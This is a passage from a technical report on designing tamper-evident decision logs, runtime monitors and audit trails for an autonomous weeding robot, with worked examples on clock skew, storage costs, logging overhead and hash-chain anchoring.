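| Goal request | Withholds it from the server and replies "not accepted" |
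| Server's acceptance of a goal | Cancels the goal and replies "not accepted" |
| Feedback or status | Tries to cancel the goal and withholds the message |
| Request for a result | Withholds it and replies "unknown"; the goal continues |
| Result | Replaces the status with "aborted" |
| Cancellation request | Withholds it and replies "rejected" |

The monitor has to answer a forbidden goal request because the client would otherwise keep waiting. Deleting a feedback message does not stop the movement it reports. Suppose the server for "weed row 14" reports a person 7 m away while the tools are turning. If the monitor only deleted that message, the planner would not receive it, and the server would keep driving the wheels. To stop the machine, the monitor has to cancel the goal, and the cancellation takes time to reach the motors.

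These reactions make it risky to rely on a log from only one side. If the monitor replaces a result, the server's log contains "succeeded" and the client's log contains "aborted" for the same goal. A complete trace needs the original message, the replacement, the rule that led to it, and the deleted feedback, which may be the only message that shows the violation.

A badly written cancellation rule could keep a robot moving by making the monitor reject a request to stop. This is another reason to send the weeding robot's stop commands straight to the motor controllers.

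### A simulated robot with an arm

Paltrinieri and Ferrando tried the monitor on a simulated Clearpath Husky with an arm and a gripper. One software package controlled the driving and another the arm, and neither had the information to determine whether their actions were safe together. Under three rules for combined actions, the robot could start driving only with its arm folded or in a carrying position, and while it drove, the arm could not begin a new movement and the gripper could not open.

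In one scenario, the robot set off on a 5 m drive, and the test program then sent a request to unfold the arm. Without the monitor, the arm moved during the drive. With the monitor, the arm stayed folded, the drive continued, and the robot could move the arm after it arrived. In the other scenario, the robot was carrying a box and, after 2 m, received a request to open the gripper. It dropped the box without the monitor but held it with the monitor.

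This shows that the monitor can reject one goal without disturbing another. But the arm started both drives in a permitted position, so neither scenario tested whether the monitor would stop the robot from setting off with its arm extended. The rules also depend on the software's status messages, so a drive counts as finished when the navigation software reports that it has ended. On the wet slope, a cancelled drive could count as finished while the robot was still sliding, and the monitor would then allow the arm to unfold.

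### What the monitoring costs

To measure the overhead, Paltrinieri and Ferrando used a very short task, in which the server calculates a sequence of numbers and sends feedback after each addition. They varied the length of the sequence, the number of client–server pairs and the number of goals per pair, giving 7,600 combinations. They ran each combination five times with the monitor and five times without it, on a desktop computer.

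The median run took 6.5 times as long with the monitor, which added 0.885 seconds to a run of up to 400 goals. In the largest test, 400 goals took 8.77 seconds with the monitor and 0.88 without it. The extra time per goal depended on the number and length of the messages the goal produced, with a median of 5.45 milliseconds for the shortest sequences and 16.8 for the longest. With a single pair, the total grew almost in proportion to the number of goals, so the monitor did not slow down as it ran.

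A delay of 16.8 milliseconds per goal hardly matters for a robot that takes several minutes to weed a row. Even if the whole delay came before a stop, the robot would travel only 2.5 cm farther. But the oracle in the benchmark approved every message without checking a rule, and the client sent its goals one after another. All messages to the oracle share one connection, so a robot with several goals in progress could wait longer. Paltrinieri and Ferrando have not yet tested simultaneous goals, cancellations, late feedback or server failures. Without those tests, nobody knows how long the monitor takes to cancel a goal on a busy robot, which is the delay that matters most when a person is in the way.

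### Recording what people did

ROSMonitoring's list shows whether a client program or the monitor requested a cancellation. If the weeding robot's planner and the operator's tablet send their requests through the same client, the trace won't show whether a person stopped the robot. ROS 2's *action_msgs* also allows clients to select goals by time as well as by identifier. A single request can therefore cancel several goals, and the trace has to list every goal that ended as a result.

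Some interventions bypass these channels. An emergency stop button may cut power to the motors directly, so the software detects only that the wheels have stopped responding. A separate logger input could record the button press. Remote control is also easy to overlook. A person steered the weeding robot by radio throughout Soncini and colleagues' recordings, yet the wheel speeds alone would look much like those of an autonomous drive. The trace needs an entry each time control passes between the software and a person, with the person's identity and the device they used.

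People also intervene without touching the controls, like the person who moved the canister in RobAuditor's demonstration. On a farm, a worker might lift a branch out of the robot's way or wave it on. Unless a camera records this or the worker reports it, the trace contains a sudden change in the surroundings with no recorded cause.

### When clocks reverse cause and effect

A trace often combines entries from several computers, each with its own clock. Suppose the weeding robot's gate runs on one computer and its brake controller on another, whose clock is 20 milliseconds behind. The gate sends the stop command at 10:14:07.600. The command arrives 5 milliseconds later, but the brake controller records its arrival at 10:14:07.585. Sorted by time, the trace shows the brakes responding before the gate sent the command, and a reviewer might conclude that someone had pressed the emergency stop.

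If an effect follows its cause after a time τ, and the clock that stamps the effect is behind the clock that stamps the cause by *o*, the recorded interval is τ − *o*. The events appear in reverse order whenever *o* is greater than τ. Short intervals are therefore the most likely to be reversed, and many of the interesting intervals in a robot last only a few milliseconds. A clock that runs slow by 20 parts per million falls 20 milliseconds behind in about 17 minutes.

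Synchronisation keeps *o* small. Soncini and colleagues took the time from a satellite receiver, which sends an exact pulse every second, so that they could manage without a mobile network. Their software adjusts the computer's clock by running it slightly faster or slower, because a sudden jump could give a later event an earlier time. Larger robots can use the Precision Time Protocol, which distributes one clock's time over the robot's network. *Boxi* (2025) reports that the difference between each computer's system clock and its network clock normally stayed below 10 microseconds, but on one computer it exceeded 1 millisecond in rare cases after lost packets.

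Wheel-sensor readings often get their timestamps only when they reach the computer. In Soncini and colleagues' system, the wheel sensors were the only ones timestamped this way. *i2Nav-Robot* (2025) describes the same limitation for a robot's wheel sensors and radar, while its cameras, lidars and satellite receivers have timestamps accurate to microseconds. The team later estimated the fixed part of the delay and corrected for it, which made the timestamps from these two sensors accurate to within milliseconds. This correction would not remove any delay that varies from message to message. At 1.5 m/s, an uncorrected delay of 100 milliseconds alone would produce an apparent deviation of 15 cm.

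A reviewer can use messages between the computers to detect a clock error after the event. A message cannot arrive before it is sent, so the stop command in the example shows that the brake controller's clock was at least 15 milliseconds slow. If the controller stamps its confirmation 07.587 and the gate receives it at 07.610, the clock was at most 23 milliseconds slow. The reviewer can then correct the times and treat the order of any two events as undecided if they are closer together than the remaining uncertainty.

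Sequence numbers establish an order without relying on clocks. If the gate numbers its commands, a reviewer can tell which came first and whether one is missing. Order can also be tracked across computers if each one keeps a counter, raises it at every event and attaches it to every message. A computer that receives a number higher than its own continues counting from that number. If the gate sends the stop command as event 41, the brake controller records its arrival as event 42 or later, whatever its clock shows. However, the numbers don't measure durations, and a reviewer cannot use them to tell which of two unconnected events came first, such as a detection on one computer and a button press on another.

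A correct order still doesn't prove that one event caused another. *Message Flow Analysis with Complex Causal Links for Distributed ROS 2 Systems* (Bédard, Lajoie and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to trace causal links between messages. If a program sends a message while it is processing another, the software links the two automatically. Many programs store incoming messages and use them later, so the developer has to declare which inputs feed which outputs. In a test with artificial driving software on two computers, one lidar message led to three vehicle commands, between 370 and 571 milliseconds later. A reviewer who picked only the next command after the lidar message would have missed the other two. Bédard and colleagues warn that the result can be incomplete or wrong if a declaration is missing or incorrect.

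### Checking that a step succeeded

A robot can move exactly as intended and still fail at its task, for example when a weeding tool passes over a weed without cutting it. RobAuditor, which supplies the success checks in the TraceBot framework, therefore checks separately whether the action worked. Kenghagho and colleagues distinguish this success check from a feasibility check, which tests whether an action can work. The software selects checking programs based on the type of action, the objects involved and the available sensors. Each program returns a decision, a confidence level, an explanation and, if necessary, a recovery plan.

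One program can check a grasp with touch sensors, and another can check it from the positions of the gripper's joints. The checks can run during the task or afterwards from stored data, so a slow check doesn't have to delay the robot. Recovery plans range from repeating the failed step to calling for a person when the robot can't continue by itself. The audit trail comes as a PDF for people and in a machine-readable form for the robot.

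RobAuditor also estimates how likely each action is to succeed, based on past attempts. The team had hardly any data on inserting bottles, so the software rated the task very hard by default. A reader of the audit trail could easily mistake that default for a history of failures, so each estimate should include the number of attempts it is based on.

The demonstration used a laboratory sterility test, where a robot can pause to look again. Plants outdoors are harder to simulate than laboratory objects, and the weeding robot has little time to look at them. If a rear camera covers 1 m of the row, each plant stays in view for 0.67 seconds, and dust from the tools may obscure it.

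Success is also harder to define. A cut weed may still look green on the soil, and one that looks dead may grow back within a week. To check reliably, the robot might need to drive along the row again days later. Even then, a position error of only 4 cm could make it confuse a surviving weed with a new one that had sprouted beside it.

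## How much to record and at what cost

A decision record for one stop, including its verdicts and execution trace, fits into a few kilobytes, but the camera images it points to can fill a disk within minutes. The robot's designers therefore have to choose which raw data to keep, and each way of saving space makes some later question impossible to answer.

### Raw data and records in numbers

Suppose the weeding robot has four colour cameras, each capturing 30 uncompressed images a second at 1920 × 1080 pixels with 3 bytes per pixel. Together they produce

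4 × 1920 × 1080 × 3 × 30 ≈ 746 million bytes per second,

or 2.7 TB an hour. A decision record takes up 2 to 5 KB, by Temel's estimate for TRACE. At ten records a second, that makes 72 to 180 MB an hour. A 1 TB drive would hold 22 minutes of the images, or more than 5,500 hours of even the larger records.

The robot can therefore record every decision, not only key actions, which also covers cases where it should have stopped but drove on. Storage only becomes a problem for large fleets. Temel estimates that 100,000 robots would produce more than 30,000 TB in six months. Temel also projects that compression could reduce this to between 2,000 and 5,000 TB, but has not tested this at scale.

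### Five ways to keep less

| Method | What the robot keeps | A question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling buffer | The last 20 seconds of raw data, if something happens | Did a knock turn the camera an hour earlier? |
| Recording on triggers | Raw data from the trigger onwards | What was in view before the trigger, or when nothing triggered a recording? |
| Lower rate | One image per camera per second | What did the detector receive between two stored images? |
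| Lossy compression | Smaller images that look much the same | Would a newer detector have found the person in the original pixels? |
| Digests | A short value for each image, with the image itself stored elsewhere | What did the image show, if the other copy is gone? |

A *rolling buffer* holds the most recent data and continuously overwrites the oldest. When something happens, the software saves the contents, so the recording includes the seconds before the event. Twenty seconds of raw images take up 15 GB, nearly all the memory of a 16 GB onboard computer. Keeping the buffer on a solid-state drive would wear out the drive. A drive rated for 600 TB of writes would reach that limit after 223 hours. A buffer also depends on someone or something noticing the event in time. If a worker reports in the evening that the robot came too close that morning, the buffer will already have overwritten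 the images.

At one image per camera per second, the volume falls to 90 GB an hour. But a person walking towards the moving robot comes 2.9 m closer between consecutive images. If the detector processes ten images a second, nine out of ten are missing from the archive, so nobody can rerun the detector on them.

*Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments* describes a black box built for hospital transport robots in the ROPOD project. Its user can set a maximum recording frequency for each data source, and its filters can ignore insignificant changes in a signal. Such filtering saves space, but a steady signal and a failed sensor then leave the same gap in the log unless the logger also stores the time of each sensor's last message.

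Lossless compression keeps every detail but takes processor time. *Learning in Orbit* (Lupu, Grauer et al., 2026) describes a small spacecraft that ran ROS 2. Compressing a 5 GB recording to about 4 GB delayed the recording's completion by about 10 minutes, so the team moved compression to the step that prepares data for transmission. A weeding robot could similarly compress its recordings while it charges.

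Lossy video compression saves far more space. At 8 Mbit/s per camera, a plausible rate for video of this size, the four cameras would produce only 14 GB an hour. However, the compression may blur the faint, low-contrast shapes that a detector is likely to miss. It also changes the digest, so a reviewer cannot match the compressed copy to a digest of the original image. The software should therefore also store a digest of the compressed file, along with the compression settings.

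Digests alone take up little space. At 32 bytes per image, the digests for the four cameras total 14 MB an hour. The raw images could stay on a removable drive in the robot while the records go to a server. If someone erases the drive, though, the images can't be recovered from the digests.

### When the trigger depends on the detector

Suppose the robot saves its buffer whenever the detector reports a person. Over a season, 50 people walk past, and plants hide one of them from the detector in every frame. The archive then contains only the 49 encounters in which the detector found the person, so a reviewer would calculate a miss rate of 0% from it, although the true rate is 2%. If the robot had injured the missed person, the archive would contain no images of the injury.

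Setting a lower threshold for saving data than for braking would preserve some near misses, but it wouldn't help when the detector produces no box for a person. The robot therefore needs at least one trigger that works without the detector, such as a contact sensor, a sudden rise in the tool motor's current, or a button that a worker can press. These triggers usually come late, so the robot must also save the preceding seconds from the rolling buffer.

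Random recording avoids the bias. Six two-second clips an hour, saved at random times, would take up 9 GB. Clips from many robots over many months could give an unbiased estimate of the miss rate. But an encounter lasting five seconds would have only about a 1% chance of being recorded, so the robot would still need its other triggers as well.

### The Decision Event Schema

The same bias can affect decision records if the software stores full details only when it considers a decision risky. Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, proposes a format of this kind, the Decision Event Schema. It dates from April 2026 and is meant for automated risk decisions such as fraud detection. It has six groups of fields:

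| Field group | Main contents | Possible entry for the weeding robot |
|---|---|---|
| Decision context | Inputs with their sources and versions; what started the decision | Lidar scan 977 and camera image 4812 |
| Decision logic | Rules or model used, output and alternatives | The 8 m rule, version 3; "stop" |
| Decision boundary | Other systems involved, and what happens if one fails | Detector and motor controllers |
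| Decision quality indicators | Confidence, age of the inputs, risk level | Score 0.7; oldest input 0.1 s |
| Human override record | Whether a person changed the decision, who and why | No override |
| Temporal metadata | Time, sequence number, digests, evidence tier | 10:14:07.4; entry 8,215 |

Each entry belongs to one of three evidence tiers. The sizes below are Solozobov's estimates, and the last column applies them to ten decisions a second.

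| Tier | Contents | Size per decision | Volume per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightweight | Identifier, type, output, time, digests and whether a person intervened | 200–500 bytes | 7–18 MB |
| Sampled | Also the inputs and a shortened account of the logic | 2–5 KB | 72–180 MB |
| Full | All six groups | 5–20 KB | 180–720 MB |

The lightweight tier is for routine decisions. A decision gets a more detailed record if its risk is high, its confidence is low, or something about it is unusual. If the weeding robot's detector misses a person, the software detects none of these conditions. It records a confident "clear" with low risk, and the lightweight entry leaves out the inputs a reviewer would need to find the mistake.

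The robot has little reason to record some decisions in less detail than others, because even if it stored every decision at the full tier, an hour of records would take up less space than one second of raw images. Tiers make more sense for systems that make thousands of decisions a second. Recording the tier in each entry is still useful on a robot, because it lets a reviewer distinguish a deliberately short entry from one that has lost data.

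Solozobov compared the schema with more than 25 existing formats, including formal standards, machine-learning formats and logs from software that checks requests against rules. None of them covered all four of the areas compared, which were model outputs, rule checks, connections between systems, and governance information such as human overrides. The closest was the decision log of the open-source program Open Policy Agent, which stores the input, the result and the rule version, but no model details, confidence or overrides. Only Solozobov's schema covers all four areas, which is expected because Solozobov chose them and designed the schema to cover them. The comparison doesn't show whether investigators would reach better conclusions with the schema.

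Solozobov assessed the schema only on paper. The speed estimates come from other researchers' benchmarks, reduced by an assumed factor to allow for larger entries. A single worker process could write an estimated 3 to 13 full entries linked by digests per second, which Solozobov considers conservative. The weeding robot makes ten decisions a second, which is within this range, so it remains unclear whether the robot could keep up.

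The paper also excludes continuous control systems. The schema's fields end with the decision's output, and none records what a machine physically did. A robot would have to add its execution trace as a later, linked entry, which the schema allows.

### How logging can delay control

ROS 2 programs consist largely of *callbacks*, functions that run when a message arrives or a timer elapses. A component called the executor decides which callback runs next. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (Casini, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the default executor finishes each callback before it starts another. It then collects the callbacks that have become ready, but takes each one only once, even if several messages have arrived for it. This description applies to the releases from 2020 to 2024.

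Suppose the weeding robot's logger shares an executor with its obstacle check, which should run every 100 ms. If a slow disk holds up the logger's callback for 300 ms, the obstacle check may start almost 300 ms late. That delay alone could use up the 290 ms the robot has to send a stop command. The check also runs once instead of three times.

An executor with several threads doesn't automatically let the logger run at the same time as a node's other callbacks. By default, all callbacks in a node, or program unit, belong to one group, and only one callback in the group can run at a time. The developer has to put the logger in a separate group or, more safely, in a separate process. Even then, the logger and the other callbacks compete for the same processor and disk.

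An older study from the University of León shows how much the storage method can matter. In 2022, Rodríguez-Lera, González-Santamarta and colleagues, in *Towards explainability in robotics*, compared seven logging set-ups for ROS 1, the predecessor of ROS 2. A simulated robot drove around an apartment for 15 minutes with each of them. Five of the results were:

| Where the log went | Entries stored | Size | Mean processor use by programs | Messages dropped |
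|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files, default format | 1,129,854 | 1,097 MB | 59% | 283 |
| Files, without topic information | 1,681,427 | 180 MB | 50% | 238 |
| Local database | 2,011,471 | 488 MB | 50% | 330 |
| Cloud database, one thread | 198,388 | 70 MB | 40% | 382 |
| Cloud database, several threads | 1,171,505 | 389 MB | 46% | 613 |

The default format added information about message topics to every entry. Without this information, the average entry shrank from 971 to 107 bytes, and the logger stored about 50% more entries in the same time. The cloud database with one thread used the processor least, but it fell so far behind that it stored only a tenth as many entries as the local database. Comparisons of loggers therefore need to include the number of entries stored as well as processor use.

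The study used a desktop computer and only one run for each set-up. It measured processor, memory, disk and network use, but not whether the robot reacted more slowly.

The ROPOD black box, a design from about 2018, was meant to keep logging from interfering with the robot. It runs on a separate Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer, with its own power supply. This keeps the logging software off the robot's main processor, but the data still have to reach the second computer. The project's paper reports no measurements of the black box's effect on the robot.

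Yu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *ros2probe*, measured this effect for ROS 2. A standard recorder subscribes to messages like any other program, and the sender usually transmits a separate copy to each subscriber. For messages of size *s* sent *f* times a second to *n* subscribers, the data rate is

*B*(*n*) = *n* · *s* · *f*, so a recorder adds at least *s* · *f*.

One of the weeding robot's cameras sends ten raw images a second to a detector on another computer, using 498 Mbit/s. If a recorder on that computer also subscribes to the images, the total rises to 995 Mbit/s, almost the full capacity of a 1 Gbit/s cable.

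In Yu and colleagues' tests, the original subscriber lost 38.5% of its messages when tools subscribed in this way and the link was full. Their own tool, ros2probe, copies selected network packets as they pass instead of subscribing, and it caused no losses. It also used up to 7 times less processor time and 28 times less memory than existing tools. The tests included laptops and two smaller computers of the kind robots carry. On one of the smaller computers, a Raspberry Pi, the SD card could not keep up with the recording.

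Because the recorder and the detector receive separate copies of each message, they lose different messages. The recording may show a person clearly in an image that never reached the detector. A reviewer could then blame the detector for missing the person, when the network had lost the image. If the detector logs the number or digest of every image it processes, the reviewer can check whether it processed that one.

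ros2probe's developers tested the tool themselves. It cannot record data that never reach a network interface, such as data that programs on the same computer exchange through shared memory. It also cannot request a lost packet again from the sender.

### Measuring the delay

Developers can measure how logging affects a particular robot by running the same recorded sensor data through its software several times, with the logger off and on. In each run, they measure the time from frame capture to the stop command, using one clock for both. Tracing tools such as ros2_tracing, which records when callbacks run, can show where any extra time went. Developers should also count the messages that the detector received, since the recorder's count may differ.

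The average delay is a poor measure of safety. If logging raised the average from 120 to 125 ms, the weeding robot would travel less than 1 cm farther. But if one decision in a thousand took 400 ms, the robot would exceed its 290 ms limit 36 times an hour. The developers therefore need to measure the longest delays, over many hours and with a nearly full disk.

Tests should also cover the moment when the robot saves its image buffer, because that may be when it has to brake for a person. Writing a 15 GB buffer to the drive at 1 GB/s takes 15 seconds. The software can instead freeze the buffer in memory and write it to the drive once the robot has stopped. This keeps the drive free for the decision record, but a power failure before the buffer is written would erase the images.

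### Working without a connection

A robot in a remote field has to treat the record on its own drive as the only copy until a server confirms receipt. The drive and its file system also have to survive sudden power cuts. Lupu and colleagues used OpenZFS, an open-source file system that can repair corrupted data and tolerate sudden power loss.

Suppose the weeding robot works for six hours without a connection and stores 1.1 GB of decision records and 149 GB of raw video in ten 20-second clips. When it reconnects at 10 Mbit/s, the records take about 14 minutes to upload and the clips take 33 hours. If the robot sent everything in the order it was recorded, a record of a near miss might wait a day behind images from earlier in the shift.

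A better order would be:

1. The robot's current state, the number and digest of its latest record, and any active fault.
2. Records of violations, refusals, emergency stops and logging failures.
3. All other decision records.
4. Compressed previews of the saved clips.
5. The raw clips, when someone requests them or the robot reaches a faster connection.

The ROPOD robots follow the simplest version of the last step. Each robot copies its data to a central server when it returns to its charging station after a mission, because parts of the hospital have no network coverage. A farm robot could do the same in its shed. It should delete a raw clip only if the server has confirmed a complete copy, or if the drive is so full that keeping the clip would leave no room for new decision records. It should record each deletion.

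A remote supervisor can check less when the connection is poor. Over a very slow link, the robot could send a message of a few hundred bytes every ten seconds with its position, speed, tool state, latest verdict and free disk space. The supervisor could then see if the robot is outside its permitted area or its logger has stopped. ROPOD's remote interface similarly displays the status of each component. But a camera listed as working may still have mud on its lens. Without an image, the supervisor also cannot independently check a detection such as "person, 12 m", so should not overrule the robot's decision to stop.

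If the connection fails completely, the supervisor has only the last message. Silence could mean that the robot has driven behind a hill, that its radio has failed or that it has overturned. A schedule helps because someone then knows to drive out if the robot has not reported from the end of the row by an agreed time. After an unanswered escalation, the robot keeps its tools off until it reconnects or a person arrives.

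## Detecting changes to the record and replaying it

The weeding robot's records may stay on its drive or the farm's server for weeks before anyone reviews them. In that time, someone could edit them or a failing drive could damage them. Cryptographic methods can reveal many such changes but cannot prevent them or show that a record was accurate when the robot wrote it.

### Who might change a record

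An outsider who breaks into the robot may want to hide the intrusion. *Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing* (Abela, Colombo and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes malware with ordinary user rights, which can still interfere with log files, from an attacker who controls the whole computer, including its operating system.

The farm that operates the robot may want to hide a near miss. Because it owns the machine, it may be able to delete logs with a few clicks, as OutdoorNav's users can. The manufacturer writes the logging software and may install updates remotely, so it could alter old records and change how the robot writes new ones.

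Faults change records too. A power cut can leave half an entry on the disk, and a worn drive can return wrong values. A simple hash chain usually reveals these changes because the digests no longer match, but it may miss changes made by a person who also recalculates the digests.

### A hash chain with three records

A *hash chain* is a sequence of records in which each contains a digest of the one before. In its simplest form, the digest of record *i* is

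*h*<sub>*i*</sub> = *H*(*h*<sub>*i*−1</sub> ‖ *r*<sub>*i*</sub>),

where *H* is the hash function, *r*<sub>*i*</sub> is the record's content and ‖ joins two pieces of data. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) describes a chain of this kind for a robot's gate. Each link includes the gate's decision and a digest of the evidence, which covers the mission version, the reason code and the safety decision.

Real digests are too long to calculate by hand, so this example uses a toy function. It multiplies the previous digest by 37, adds the distance in tenths of a metre and keeps the last three digits. The starting value is 251, and the robot stores three records of one encounter:

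| Record | Content | Original digest | Digest if record 2 contains 9.4 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person at 12.0 m; drive on | 407 | 407 |
| 2 | Person at 8.4 m; stop | 143 | 153 |
| 3 | At rest, person at 7.6 m | 367 | 737 |

Suppose someone changes 8.4 m to 9.4 m so that the robot seems to have braked earlier. The new content gives the digest 153, but record 2 still contains 143, so the check fails there. If the forger corrects that digest, the check fails at record 3, which still has 143 as the previous digest. Correcting that value too changes record 3's own digest to 737. To hide one change, the forger has to recalculate every digest from the changed record to the end of the log.

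The toy function is easy to defeat, because changing 8.4 m to 108.4 m leaves the digest at 143. For a real hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same digest. The software also has to write the same data the same way every time, because "8.4" and "8.40" have different digests. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder that uses a binary format for this reason. It logs the actions of AI software agents, not robots, but its chain works in the same way.

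### What a chain alone cannot detect

If a forger replaces the three digests with 407, 153 and 737, the log is consistent again, and no check of the log alone will reveal the change. A computer can recalculate even a long chain quickly. Someone can also delete record 3, because records 1 and 2 still form a valid chain. This would remove the end of the log, where the most important records are after a collision.

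Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The chain alone detected every reordering and nine out of ten edits and deletions, but missed changes to the final event. It detected none of the *forks*, in which two versions of a log share the same beginning. Storing a separate set of digests for every 100 events raised detection of edits and deletions to 100%, but the test did not tamper with those digests. An attacker who controlled the computer could recalculate them too. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that detecting after a break-in that the end of a log has been deleted requires copies stored elsewhere.

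No chain can detect data that were false when they were recorded. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) makes this point about Secure ROS 2, which authenticates programs and encrypts their messages. This protects a lidar reading as it passes through the robot but doesn't show that the reading matches the robot's surroundings. A chain also can't show that a decision is missing if the software never sent it to the logger, because the omission leaves no gap in the chain.

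### Signatures and anchors

A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can calculate but anyone with the matching public key can check. If the weeding robot signs every digest, an outsider without the key cannot replace its log. But the farm might be able to extract the key from its own robot. Signatures also don't reveal that records have been deleted from the end of the log, because the signatures on the remaining records are still valid.

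An *anchor* is a copy of the latest digest kept where the log's owner cannot alter it. For example, if the robot sends "record 3, digest 367" to the farm's insurer, a forged log whose last digest is 737 would not match the anchor, and neither would a log cut off after record 2.

Records written since the last anchor remain exposed. If the robot writes *r* records a second and sends an anchor every *T* seconds, someone could delete or rewrite up to

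*n* = *rT*

records without contradicting any anchor. At ten records a second and a speed of 1.5 m/s, this gives:

| Time between anchors | Records exposed | Distance driven |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 100 | 15 m |
| 1 minute | 600 | 90 m |
| 1 hour | 36,000 | 5.4 km |
| 6 hours without a connection | 216,000 | 32.4 km |

The digest fits into the robot's ten-second status message, even over a slow link. *AuthGuard-R* suggests that a high-risk deployment could anchor after every privileged action. The weeding robot could send an extra anchor after each stop, refusal or violation.

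An operator could disconnect the antenna to gain more time to edit the log, so whoever keeps the anchors should record when one is overdue. Hills and radio faults will also cause innocent delays.

A dishonest keeper could also show one version of the log to the insurer and another to a regulator. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording AI agents, counters this by requiring independent witnesses to sign each digest before anyone accepts it.

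Bindschaedler and colleagues send their anchors to a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, so that the parties to a dispute don't have to agree beforehand on who keeps them. They measured the computing work on a test network and estimated that a thousand anchors would cost $6,885 on Ethereum but about $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. Anchoring the weeding robot's record every ten seconds would cost about $2,480 an hour on Ethereum or $0.83 an hour on the cheaper network. If the farm, its insurer and the manufacturer can agree on who keeps the anchors, a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler. An anchor, like any digest, cannot restore lost data.

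### Protected keys and receipts: two designs from 2023

Abela and colleagues proposed combining runtime monitoring of ROS robots with tamper-evident log files. Their design uses ROSMonitoring, which monitors messages; SealFS, a file system for logs; and a hardware security module, a separate device that computes with secret keys without releasing them.

Before the robot starts work, the module generates a long random key, and someone stores a copy in a safe place. For each log entry, the module uses the next piece of the key to calculate a check value and then overwrites that piece. An attacker who takes over the robot at 10:20 cannot forge the check value of an entry from 10:14, because the piece of key needed is no longer on the robot. This property, called *forward integrity*, protects even entries the robot has not yet anchored.

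If each piece of key were 32 bytes long, the weeding robot would use about 1.2 MB of key an hour. It would need no connection while working, because the key could be copied beforehand. But anyone who has the copy can forge entries as well as check them, so someone other than the farm should keep it.

When they published, Abela and colleagues had built only a prototype that connects ROSMonitoring to another monitoring tool, Larva, and were still working on the rest. They found that isolating the monitor from other programs hardly affected speed, but they measured this with a chat application rather than a robot.

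*Accountability of Things* (Koisser and Sadeghi, 2023) describes a scheme for large numbers of devices. A trusted "log notary", such as a manufacturer or a regulator, receives only the digest and time of each log entry. Every hour it sorts each device's digests by time and combines them in pairs, then keeps combining the results in pairs until a single digest, the *root*, remains.

If someone later alters the log, recalculating the tree gives a different root. The notary also keeps 16 bits for each of 4,096 slices of the hour, taken from positions it keeps secret, so it can narrow down when the altered entry occurred to about 0.9 seconds. The roots and these bits take up about 8 KB per device per hour, however many entries the device writes. A forger who changes entries in every slice can hide which change mattered, but not that someone tampered with the log.

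Other machines can hold receipts that prove a log entry existed. Suppose the weeding robot tells a passing tractor that it will wait at the end of the row. The robot sends the tractor a copy of the log entry, and the tractor gets from the notary the few digests that connect this entry to the root. The tractor's owner can then prove that the entry existed even if the farm later deletes the robot's entire log. A person walking past holds no such receipt, so this helps mainly with disputes over interactions between machines.

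The scheme tolerates irregular connections. While offline, the device keeps a hash chain and overwrites each value with the next, so an attacker who breaks in later cannot recalculate the chain from an earlier point. The device also has to send a closing value for each hour, and if that value doesn't arrive, the notary can detect that the end is missing. In a test on a server, the prototype processed about 719,000 entries a second, enough for more than 70,000 weeding robots. Koisser and Sadeghi did not test it with devices in the field.

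Since then, *ROSMonitoring 2.0* (2024) has extended *ROSMonitoring* to services and ordered topics, and Paltrinieri and Ferrando have extended it to actions. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) presents Nitro, which collects and protects log entries inside the Linux kernel to reduce overhead. *AUDITA* (2026) mentions a draft internet standard for hash-chained records of AI agents. The draft has no receipts and allows only one program to write each log.

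Researchers have also proposed using protected hardware to check the logging software. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares an operator's own log to an aircraft crew's logbook. A flight recorder is more trustworthy because someone else builds and seals it. Similarly, a protected chip can measure the software that writes the log and sign the result, so an outside reviewer can check whether the robot ran the approved version. This would reveal that an operator had modified the logger, but it would not detect sensor problems such as mud on a lens.

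### Traceable World State

Li (2026), in *Traceable World State*, applies a hash chain to what a robot believes about its surroundings. Li, who also designed *CoreSense*, published the work as a preprint in October 2026. The software stores the robot's beliefs as numbered revisions. Each revision lists objects, relations between them and observations, with confidence values and evidence links from the objects and relations to the observations. An update *u* turns revision *r* into the next one:

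*S*<sub>*r*+1</sub> = *F*(*S*<sub>*r*</sub>, *u*).

Suppose revision 41 of the weeding robot's state contains a person at 12.0 m, with a link to lidar scan 977. A new scan puts the person at 11.9 m, and the update creates revision 42. If a slower program then sends an update based on revision 41, the software rejects it as out of date. The software also does not allow a program to delete an object that a relation still references. A decision record can cite revision 42, so a reviewer can later reconstruct exactly what information the planner had.

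For the main test, Li used 103 simulated movement recordings of a Unitree G1 humanoid robot, totaling 78,369 frames. The software checked every frame but logged only 50 per recording, or 5,150 updates. Replaying the updates reproduced the final state exactly in all 103 cases. An ordinary log with the same data also preserved every final state, so the test shows that the software works as designed but doesn't show that it preserves more than an ordinary log.

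Li then damaged each log in four ways: changing a record, deleting one from the middle, swapping two neighbours and duplicating one. The software detected all 412 corruptions. The check on the ordinary log, which tested only whether each line was readable, detected none. The test did not include deleting the end of a log or recalculating the digests after a change. Li notes that detecting a deleted end or a replaced log requires a trusted copy of the last digest.

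The protected logs took up 66.22 MB instead of 65.10 MB, an increase of 1.72%, or about 220 bytes per record. The percentage is low because the records averaged more than 12 KB. The same 220 bytes would add 11% to a 2 KB decision record.

In a separate test, writing slowed as the chain grew, because the program rechecked the whole chain before adding each record. Appending 10 records one at a time took 0.02 seconds, 100 took 2.1 seconds and 500 took 52 seconds. If the same pattern held on the weeding robot, the logger would fall behind after about 24 seconds of driving, and after an hour each new record would take about 15 seconds to add.

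Li suggests keeping a verified position in memory or adding records in batches. Hashing was fast in Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder, taking a median of about 48 microseconds per event, but preparing an anchor for every hundredth event took up to about 30 milliseconds.

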